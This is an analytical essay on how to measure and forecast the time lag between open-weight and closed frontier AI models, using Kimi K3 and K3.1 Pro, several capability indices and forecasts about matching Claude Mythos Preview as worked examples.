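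Luck matters more at thresholds near the ceiling, where a score determines ability less precisely. *A benchmark is a sensor*, by Ihle and Mathias Bynke, estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 determines a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, and a score of 95% to within about 4. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, those errors equal about three weeks of progress at 50% and three and a half months at 95%. The figure for 95% is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that random errors are equally large at every score, and they tend to be smaller near the ceiling.

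### Has the lag grown since January 2025?

The same method had given a similar answer on much less data. In the summer of 2025, results from WeirdML alone showed that R1, its May update and several newer Chinese models had all failed to match the advance that began with o1-preview 11 months earlier. The conclusion then was that the lag was not shrinking, though it depended on a single benchmark and very few open-weight models near the frontier. The 2026 study includes WeirdML, so it is not a fully independent confirmation. But the public benchmarks, which share no questions with the private ones, also show the lag increasing after January 2025. Meta's decline as an open-weight developer does not explain the increase, since the results from July 2024 onwards are almost the same with Chinese models alone.

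Other measurements don't show a general increase. Interconnects AI says the ECI lag has stayed between roughly three and seven months since R1. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* calculates backward-looking lags on 18 metrics from Artificial Analysis, and the average is almost flat at just under five months. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the release-day lag has fallen from almost ten months for DeepSeek V3, in December 2024, to between 2 and 3.5 months.

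Doubleword's separate results suggest why these trends differ. In coding, the lag fell from 15 months to one or two, while on most of the other metrics it rose moderately. An index that weights coding heavily can therefore show open-weight models catching up while they fall further behind on most other tests. The trend also depends on its starting point. DeepSeek V3 and R1 came out less than a month apart, one near the longest lag on record and the other near the shortest, so a trend that starts from either will exaggerate the change.

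## Conflicting lag estimates for Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and analysts soon disagreed about whether it was weeks or months behind the best American models. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", but *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that he thought a gap of "a matter of weeks" remained, down from six to eight months. The newsletter Interconnects suggested three to five months. The blogger scaling01 calculated lags of 1.2 to 6.1 months across two indices.

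Moonshot's own results could support the claim that K3 had caught up. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on 19, but it beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12. However, 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic tasks, and scaling01 points out that none tested long documents, cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.

### Four ways to date a match

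Developers release models weeks or months apart, so the leader has rarely had a model with exactly the follower's score. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave K3 a score of 57 on the Intelligence Index. Opus 4.8 had 56 and Fable 5 had 60. An analyst can then date the match in four ways:

- Take the next model above, which is Fable 5. Anthropic released it 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. This is the first-crossing method.
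- Take the next model below, Opus 4.8, which came out 49 days before K3.
- Interpolate between the two. K3 is a quarter of the way from 56 to 60, so the match falls a quarter of the way between the two release dates, 46 days before K3.
- Fit a smooth curve to each country's frontier and measure the horizontal distance between the curves.

If American developers improved gradually, they passed K3's level sometime between the two releases. The lag measured from the model above is then too short, and the lag measured from the model below is too long. The table shows scaling01's results for all four methods on the Intelligence Index and a preliminary version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

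| Way of dating the match | Intelligence Index | Preliminary ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Next model above | 1.2 months (Fable 5) | 4.4 months (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| Interpolation | 1.5 months | 5.3 months |
| Next model below | 1.6 months (Opus 4.8) | 5.3 months (GPT-5.3 Codex) |
| Fitted curves | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

Switching from the Intelligence Index to the ECI adds between three and four months to the estimated lag, whatever the method. Changing the method shifts the estimate by at most 1.7 months.

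On the ECI, interpolation gives almost the same lag as comparing K3 with the model just below it, because K3 scored only about 2% of the way from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.4 Pro. If K3 had scored very slightly lower, GPT-5.3 Codex would have become the next model above it, and the first-crossing lag would have jumped from 4.4 months to 5.3. The interpolated lag, however, would hardly have changed. This stability is an advantage when scores are noisy, as K3's was, with a 90% range of 153.9 to 158.2 around a central estimate of 155.5.

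Compared with the other models' scores in Epoch AI's May data, the top of that range gives a first-crossing lag of 2.8 months and the bottom gives 7.1 months. Even 2.8 months is well above the 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Intelligence Index, so noise in K3's ECI probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

### Fitted curves and the return of the units

Rescaling the scores can't change which models are just above and below K3, and it barely affects the interpolation between them, as in the first section. For example, squaring the three scores moves K3's match by about two hours.

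The effect on fitted curves can be much larger. In the invented example from the first section, the leader scored 20, 40, 60, 70 and 80 at six-month intervals, and the follower scored 10, 20, 40, 50 and 60. The table shows the distance in month 24 between straight lines fitted by least squares to each developer's scores, both for the original scores and for two rescalings that keep them in the same order.

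| Scale | Lag by first crossing | Lag between fitted lines |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 12 months | 8.8 months |
| Squared scores | 12 months | 11.7 months |
| Logits | 12 months | 8.2 months |

The distance between the lines changes by up to three and a half months because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. An analyst who fits a trend has to choose a scale on which progress is linear, and so has to assume how much progress each point represents. scaling01 fitted S-shaped curves to the Intelligence Index, which can't go above 100, and straight lines to the ECI.

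Despite this, scaling01 prefers fitted curves. They treat the leader and the follower alike, are less sensitive to the timing of single releases, and show whether the gap is growing. But they also smooth over sudden changes, which scaling01 admits could put K3 at a disadvantage. On the Intelligence Index, the fitted lag of 2.9 months is nearly twice the interpolated one, probably because K3 scored well above the Chinese trend. scaling01 doubts that K3 began a new trend. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, a little under twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but neither of the two earlier breaks in trend was due to model size. The first came with reasoning models in 2024, and the second, which is more debatable, came with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

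The fitted lag is therefore better read as an estimate for Chinese developers in general in mid-2026, and the range between the models above and below K3 is more informative about K3.

### Linking the two indices with a logit

When scaling01 began the analysis, K3 had no ECI, so the blogger tried to predict one from its Intelligence Index score. The two indices are closely correlated across older models, but a straight-line fit predicts too high an ECI for very weak models and for strong ones, and too low an ECI for those scoring about 10 to 30 on the Intelligence Index.

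The cause is that the Intelligence Index is bounded and the ECI isn't. In item response theory, the logit of a benchmark score rises linearly with ability. If the Intelligence Index behaves roughly like a single large benchmark, its logit should therefore rise linearly with the ECI. Its raw score doesn't, because a one-point gain near the bottom of the scale represents a larger gain in ability than one in the middle.

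Using logits instead of raw scores reduced the average absolute error of the predictions by 37.2%. Both formulas have two parameters, a slope and an intercept, so the improvement didn't come from adding parameters.

The formula gave K3 an ECI of 158.3, with an 80% range of 154.5 to 162.0. Before the article was finished, Epoch AI published its first results for K3, and scaling01 combined these with Moonshot's own results to calculate the preliminary score of 155.5. The prediction was almost 3 points too high, though the preliminary score was within the 80% range. On the May scores, 158.3 would have put K3 between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro and cut its lag to 2.8 months.

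A strictly increasing conversion can't change a lag when the analyst applies it to every model. Here, only K3 would have had a converted score, while its rivals had scores from the ECI itself. The comparison would therefore have left out any unusual weakness of K3's in a skill that counts for more in the ECI than in the Intelligence Index. Mathematics seems to be one such skill. K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath, but July's Intelligence Index included no dedicated mathematics test, and agents and coding made up 58% of its weight.

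### The joint British and American cybersecurity tests

A week after the announcement, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported results on two hacking tests. In ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. In "The Last Ones", a model must take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps. The institutes estimate that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

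| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench flaws exploited to run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The decimals and GLM-5.2's zero come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven.

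The institutes did not convert these scores into a lag in months. They ran only selected tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. They also turned off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the scores compare what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them.

The Decoder says the results fit the range of four to seven months that the UK's AISI gives for open-weight models, but AISI based that range on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says AISI planned to test K3 in the same way once the weights were out. It also warns that the range doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. A lag of four to seven months is therefore plausible for K3,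 but these tests didn't measure it.

The Decoder suggests that K3 may be weak at hacking because Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would contain little about writing exploits. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of copying Fable in this way. The filters could explain K3's hacking scores, but not its results on FrontierMath.

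### Kimi K3.1 Pro: 52, 64 or 93 days

Lag estimates for Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also differ, this time mostly because they use different dates. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had at least the same score to the day the open model's weights became public. For K3.1 Pro, that closed model is Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, and the weights appeared 64 days later, on 4 November. Counted to 3 December, when Raschka published the analysis, the lag was 93 days.

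K3.1 Pro had not changed in those 29 days, but its lag had grown by a day every day, as Kimi K2.6's had earlier in the year. The lag of the best open-weight model therefore rises steadily until a better one comes out, then drops. The table shows this lag from K3 to K3.1 Pro, assuming that no other open-weight model overtook K3 on Raschka's index in between.

| Date in 2026 | Best open-weight model | Lag |
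|---|---|---|
| 27 July | Kimi K3 (weights released) | 95 days |
| 3 November | Kimi K3 | 194 days |
| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights released) | 64 days |
| 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

While K3 led, the lag averaged about 145 days (4.7 months), compared with 3.1 months on the day its weights came out.

The lag at release is easy to confuse with the current lag. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro reached Fable 5.1's level "within 93 days". It took 64 days, and the other 29 passed after it had reached that level.

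Even 64 days may overstate the lag for some purposes. Willison (2026) noted at the time, in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, that the model was available through Moonshot's own service from 23 October. That is 52 days after Fable 5.1. The October date is better for comparing what Moonshot and Anthropic can build. The date the weights were released matters to people who want to run or modify the model themselves, and to anyone worried about what happens when its developer can no longer withdraw it. The lag on the current date describes what those people have now.

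Raschka gives the lag at release for several other models. The closed models in the table's first three rows are inferred from the dates.

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release | First closed model at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
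| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

These figures don't show open-weight models falling further behind in December. Ergo was the best American open-weight model but scored 323 on Raschka's index, below K3.1 Pro's 337, so the overall lag on 3 December was 93 days, not 177. The other four lags show no clear trend, and they leave out the waiting time between releases. R1's lag of 130 days matches the figure in Ihle's study because both count from o1-preview.

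### When the index changes version

Raschka did not use the Intelligence Index, because Artificial Analysis keeps changing its tests. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine versions for 2026, four of them from September. When tests become too easy, the firm replaces them with harder ones, so the same model's score can fall sharply between versions.

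| Model | July 2026 | 1 September | Later in September (version 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not released | 66 | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 62 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 61 | 47 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | Not listed | 44 |

The September columns come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and the firm's announcement of version 4.3. Mixing versions can produce absurd lags. K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, and GPT-5.5 had the same score in June under version 4.1. Comparing the two would suggest that the models match and that K3.1 Pro was six months behind when Moonshot launched it. K3.1 Pro would also seem worse than K3, which scored 57 in July.

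New tests change how models compare as well as lowering their scores. Lower scores alone would leave the lags within a version unchanged. But between July and version 4.3, Fable 5's lead over K3 grew from 3 points to 6, and the ratio of their odds rose from 1.13 to 1.27, so K3 did relatively worse on the newer tests even allowing for the lower scores. Raschka also points out in notes on the index that scores from different versions can reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

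Raschka estimated the lags using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index v1, which is a separate scale from the Intelligence Index, not an old version of it. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate of general capability, made by applying item response theory to the firm's tests. Like the ECI, it can therefore compare models released years apart, even though the tests have changed.

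The blogger datamager independently tried the same approach after noticing that the top Intelligence Index score had fallen from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, although models had clearly improved. datamager rebuilt old leaderboards from the Internet Archive and put them on one scale. When older models were retested with a new set of tests, their scores on this scale stayed within 1%, while the published scores had moved by about 30% on average.

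Even with a stable scale, which model ranks higher can depend on the index. Fable 5.1 scores at least as high as K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index, but it was 2 points behind on the October version of the Intelligence Index, where only Claude Opus 5.5, with 58, scored above K3.1 Pro. Opus 5.5 was not yet among the leading models when Artificial Analysis announced version 4.3 in September, so K3.1 Pro's lag at launch was less than 52 days on the Intelligence Index.

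### From 37 days to 95

Raschka's estimate of 95 days for K3 and scaling01's shortest estimate, 37 days, both use first crossings, so the method of dating the match can't explain the difference. The choice of release date explains only 11 of the 58 days. scaling01 counted to the announcement on 16 July, while Raschka counted to Moonshot's release of the weights on 27 July (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

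The other 47 days come from the choice of index. Raschka doesn't name the closed model that matched K3, but 95 days before 27 July is 23 April, the day GPT-5.5 came out. scaling01's match, Fable 5, came out 47 days later, on 9 June. GPT-5.5 scored 2 points below K3 on the Intelligence Index but must have scored at least as high as K3 on the Progress Index, which more than doubles the lag.

With the ECI included, K3's first-crossing lag has six values, depending on the index and on which date counts as its release.

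| Index | First closed model at K3's level | Lag at announcement | Lag when weights appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, July version | Claude Fable 5 (9 June) | 37 days | 48 days |
| Progress Index v1 | GPT-5.5 (23 April) | 84 days | 95 days |
| Preliminary ECI | GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March) | 133 days | 144 days |

Both the Progress Index and the ECI use item response theory, but datamager's index is evidence that the method isn't what makes their lags longer. It also applies item response theory to Artificial Analysis' results, yet K3 scores 1,846 on it, 54 points below the leader, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 1,900. At the rates of progress datamager considers, 302 to 519 points a year, that gap is a lag of only 1.2 to 2.1 months.

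The choice of tests is a more likely cause. The Progress Index that Raschka used in December could include tests from the autumn, and K3 had already lost ground to Fable 5 by version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index. The ECI includes FrontierMath, where K3 was weak. The Intelligence Index's lag of five to seven weeks may be the most relevant to a company that wants an agent for office work or coding. Three to five months is easier to defend as an estimate of K3's lag in general ability, because the two indices that produced it cover a wider range of tests or a longer period.

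## Forecasts made from lags

By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had found tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities, and developers had fixed only a small fraction of them. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind Anthropic's and concluded that developers had roughly that long to fix the rest, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*.

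The basic forecast is a single addition:

date the follower reaches a level = date the leader reached it + lag.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so with a lag of 6 to 12 months, a Chinese model would match it between October 2026 and April 2027. About a month of that time had passed when Amodei spoke.

The formula takes a forward-looking lag, but most published lags are backward-looking. Using a backward-looking lag instead assumes that the lag is stable. The forecaster also has to know when the leader reached the level, and needs a measure on which both developers' scores are comparable.

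Lags have not been very stable. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of 7 months, with lags ranging from 4 to 14 months. Adding the average to 7 April gives a match on 7 November 2026, while the shortest and longest lags give August 2026 and June 2027.

A range this wide matters less when the deadline is distant. One question in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* asks whether an open-source model would have GPT-4's capabilities before 2027. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the answer would be yes for any lag under 45 months, and DeepSeek-V2 took about 14. The question resolved as yes, with forecasters putting the probability at 99%.

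Amodei's forecast is harder to score, but Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity, which fits the early part of his range. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from patches that had not yet reached users, which is probably easier than what Mythos Preview did, which was to find unknown flaws.

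### Doubleword's forecast for 3 December 2026

In about June 2026, Jamie Dborin of Doubleword predicted that a "frontier open source LLM" would come out on 3 December. Dborin's criterion was a lag of zero on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The backward-looking lag on that index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero around 3 December.

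The prediction failed. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index. The first closed model to score at least as high as K3.1 Pro was Claude Opus 5.5, which came out between 1 September and 23 October. The lag on 3 December was therefore between 41 and 93 days, assuming no other open-weight model had overtaken K3.1 Pro. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo that week, but by Raschka's count it was almost six months behind.

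The forecast had come closer to being right in October, when K3.1 Pro launched 3 points behind Opus 5.5. Willison noted that no open-weight model, or model about to become one, had scored so close to the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* still classed the model as proprietary because its weights were not yet public.

A straight line through a falling lag eventually reaches zero, whatever caused the fall, and after that it predicts that open-weight models will be ahead. Dborin was half joking about the date, and the same post gives a reason to doubt it. The average lag across all 18 of Doubleword's metrics was flat at just under five months, so extending that line would never have predicted that open-weight models would catch up. In December, the lag on Raschka's index was about three months, which was between the two forecasts.

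### When Chinese models will match Mythos Preview

In July 2026, scaling01 forecast when Chinese models would match Mythos Preview on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's score only on its own version of the index, so scaling01 converted it to an ECI of 161, with a 90% range of 158 to 166, and extended the trend of the best Chinese scores until it reached 161. *On Kimi K3* notes that K3's preliminary ECI was exactly on the Chinese trend line, which made the extrapolation look reasonable.

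| Trend | ECI points gained per year | Reaches 161 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models | Not stated | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |
| Moonshot only | 13.8 | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
| Z.ai only | 16.2 | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |

Moonshot's date can be roughly checked from K3, which scored 155.5 in mid-July. At 13.8 points a year, gaining another 5.5 points takes 4.8 months, which gives early December. The fitted date is slightly later because the line passes a little below K3.

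The three central dates can't all be right. The best Chinese score is the highest by any Chinese developer, so China can't first reach 161 in March if Moonshot reaches it in December. However, the trends for single developers rely on fewer models, so one unusual release can change them considerably.

The date ranges are also based on a Mythos Preview score of exactly 161. A score of 158 would move Moonshot's date about 2.6 months earlier, and a score of 166 would move it about 4.3 months later.

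Even an accurately measured target can move when Epoch AI refits the index. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but Epoch AI's figure in November was 169. At 14 points a year, that difference equals 2.6 months. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method in 2026, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. A better criterion would therefore be a score at least equal to Mythos Preview's on the same version of the index.

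K3.1 Pro may already have reached the target by early December, before the start of the 90% range for the best Chinese models. On Raschka's index, it is above Claude Fable 5, which has an ECI of 160, and no higher than Fable 5.1, which has an ECI of 164. But K3 was roughly level with GPT-5.5 there, and its preliminary ECI was two or three points lower than GPT-5.5's. A similar shortfall would put K3.1 Pro between about 157 and 162. March therefore looks somewhat late as a central estimate. Simply adding seven months to 7 April gives 7 November, which may turn out to be closer.

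### Why two trends cross on one index and not on another

scaling01 also predicted that Chinese models would pass American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027, though an endnote to the same article says early 2027. Moonshot alone would pass Anthropic in February 2027. On the ECI, the same analysis found no future crossing.

Straight-line forecasts tend to cross on a bounded scale because the leader's gains shrink first as it nears the top. In the earlier invented example of a constant eight-month lag, the leader rises from 88% to 98.2% between months 8 and 16, while the follower rises from 50% to 88%. Straight lines through these scores cross in month 19, at an impossible score of 102%. If we convert the scores to logits, which have no maximum, both developers gain 0.25 a month and the lines stay parallel.

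S-shaped curves like scaling01's avoid impossible scores, but they can still cross. Suppose the leader's logit grows at a rate of a_L and the follower's at a_F, and they reach a score of 50 at times t_L and t_F. The curves meet when

a_L × (t − t_L) = a_F × (t − t_F).

This equation has exactly one solution unless the two rates are equal, and fitted rates almost never are. If the follower is behind now, the crossing is in the future if the follower's rate is higher and in the past if the leader's rate is higher. A practical ceiling below 100 makes a future crossing more likely, because the leader's slowdown near that ceiling lowers its fitted growth rate.

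This probably explains little of scaling01's crossing. The best scores in July were around 60, near the middle of the scale, where compression is weakest. When scaling01 converted the scores to logits, Moonshot and Z.ai still had higher peak rates of improvement than the American developers. Individual tests in the index may have been near their ceilings, but the choice of tests is a more likely cause of the crossing. scaling01 suggests that developers can train for the index's well-known tests, that Chinese developers may learn from American models' answers, and that looking only at the two fastest-growing Chinese developers exaggerates the trend.

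On the ECI, the American trend was rising faster, so the lines were moving apart. This depends on the data as well as the scale, since trends on an unbounded scale can also cross. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's time horizons and found doubling times of 3.9 months for open-weight models and 5.5 months for closed ones, with open-weight models 4.4 months behind. These figures imply that closed models have horizons 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long, and that open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. If closed models instead double their horizons every 3.6 months, the figure reported from METR's November update, they improve faster than open-weight models and the trends would not cross.

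### How much progress there is in a month

A month of lag corresponds to a larger ability gap when the leader is improving quickly. The table shows, for three rates of progress, the ability gap at a four-month lag and the lag at a constant 8-point gap.

| Leader's pace | Gap after a four-month lag | Lag for an 8-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 ECI points a year | 2.3 points | 13.7 months |
| 14 ECI points a year | 4.7 points | 6.9 months |
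| 28 ECI points a year | 9.3 points | 3.4 months |

If the leader's pace doubles from 14 to 28 points a year and the lag stays at four months, the gap in ability also doubles. A headline that open-weight models are "still four months behind" would not show this. If the leader instead slows to 7 points a year, the same lag means that the gap has halved. The lag can also change while the gap stays the same. If the leader's pace doubles and the gap stays at 8 points, the lag halves, and the follower seems to be catching up although it is no closer in ability.

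Epoch AI found that the frontier's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024. At the later pace of about 15 points a year, a four-month lag equals 5 points, up from 2.6 before the change. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, 24 points more than GPT-5 had scored 15 months earlier. At that pace, about 19 points a year, a four-month lag equals 6.4 points.

Acceleration also makes the simple forecast less reliable. Suppose the leader has been gaining 28 points a year and is four months ahead, while the follower gains 14. The gap is 9.3 points, so at that pace the follower will need eight months to reach the leader's current score. A forecast that adds the backward-looking lag of four months to today's date would be four months too early. The forecast is correct only if the follower repeats the leader's acceleration four months later.

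### Withheld models and hidden start dates

Because Mythos Preview was much more capable than earlier models, Anthropic released it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's own employees had been using it since 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement, although scaling01 cautions that this may have been a different version. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, to the public on 9 June. A forecaster can therefore measure a lag from the first internal use, the announcement or the public release of Fable 5.

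| Starting date | Event | Lag if Moonshot matches it on 23 December 2026 | Lag if China matches it on 7 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic's employees have access | 302 days | 376 days |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces the model | 260 days | 334 days |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | 197 days | 271 days |

scaling01 counted from April because nobody outside the companies knows when their other models were first in use internally. For comparing what two developers can build, the lag between releases needs a correction:

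lag in ability = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay.

Each delay is the time between a model's first internal use and its release. Only the difference between the two developers' delays affects the gap, so if Anthropic waits 42 days and Moonshot 14, the actual gap is 28 days longer than the gap between release dates. scaling01 similarly estimates that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month.

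A forecaster should add a lag to the date of the same kind of event used to measure it. For example, adding a lag between public releases to 24 February would put the follower's public release 42 days too early.

Counting a withheld model like Mythos Preview increases the score gap and the forward-looking lag, but it doesn't change K3's backward-looking lag, because Mythos Preview was far above K3. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* puts the gap at under two months without Mythos Preview, since Kimi K2.6 slightly outscored the two-month-old Claude Opus 4.6. Counting Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview raises the estimate to about six months. Because Mythos Preview was much stronger than K2.6, the six months make more sense as a forward-looking lag.

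Withheld models can also change the trend that a forecaster extrapolates. Anthropic's pace on the ECI is 25 points a year with Mythos Preview and 18.1 without it. If leading developers start holding their models back for longer, the closed frontier will appear to advance later. Measured lags will then shrink even if no follower has improved, and forecasts based on them will give dates that are too early. scaling01 suspects this is partly why K3 seemed to have caught up in July.

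### Forecasts of parity and of first place

*The Metric*, an anonymous project, measures how long open-weight models take to match the first closed model to cross each of seven thresholds on SWE-bench Verified. It reports that this lag fell from 440 days to 106. Adding 106 days to the date Mythos Preview was announced gives a forecast that an open-weight model would match it by 22 July 2026, but in CAISI's July results GLM-5.2 was still 14 points behind Mythos Preview on that benchmark. Some of the fall may come from leaving out lags that have not yet ended.

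The project's main forecast extrapolates scores instead. *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?* explains this forecast, which gives an 85% chance that open-weight models will match Mythos Preview in reasoning, software engineering and cybersecurity before the end of 2026. The cybersecurity threshold is 83.1% on CyberGym, which GLM-5.3 has already passed in Z.ai's own tests. But GLM-5.3 was far behind Claude Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, so passing the threshold doesn't show that it can match the leading models at hacking in general.

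Taking first place requires more than matching an earlier leader, because the leader keeps releasing models. The State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicted that a Chinese developer would overtake American ones on a major leaderboard, such as Arena's or the Intelligence Index. K3's top rank for building web pages did not fulfill the prediction, which requires first place on a broad leaderboard. K3.1 Pro came close in October but did not take first place.

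FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, considered whether an open-weight model would be alone in first place on a major leaderboard for a total of at least 91 days in 2027, with a tied day counting as half. Before K3 came out, it estimated a 35 to 45% chance of a brief lead but a 13% chance of meeting the full criterion. Its reasons included the four-month lag on the ECI and the fact that the median lead at the frontier lasts about seven weeks, well short of the 91 days required.
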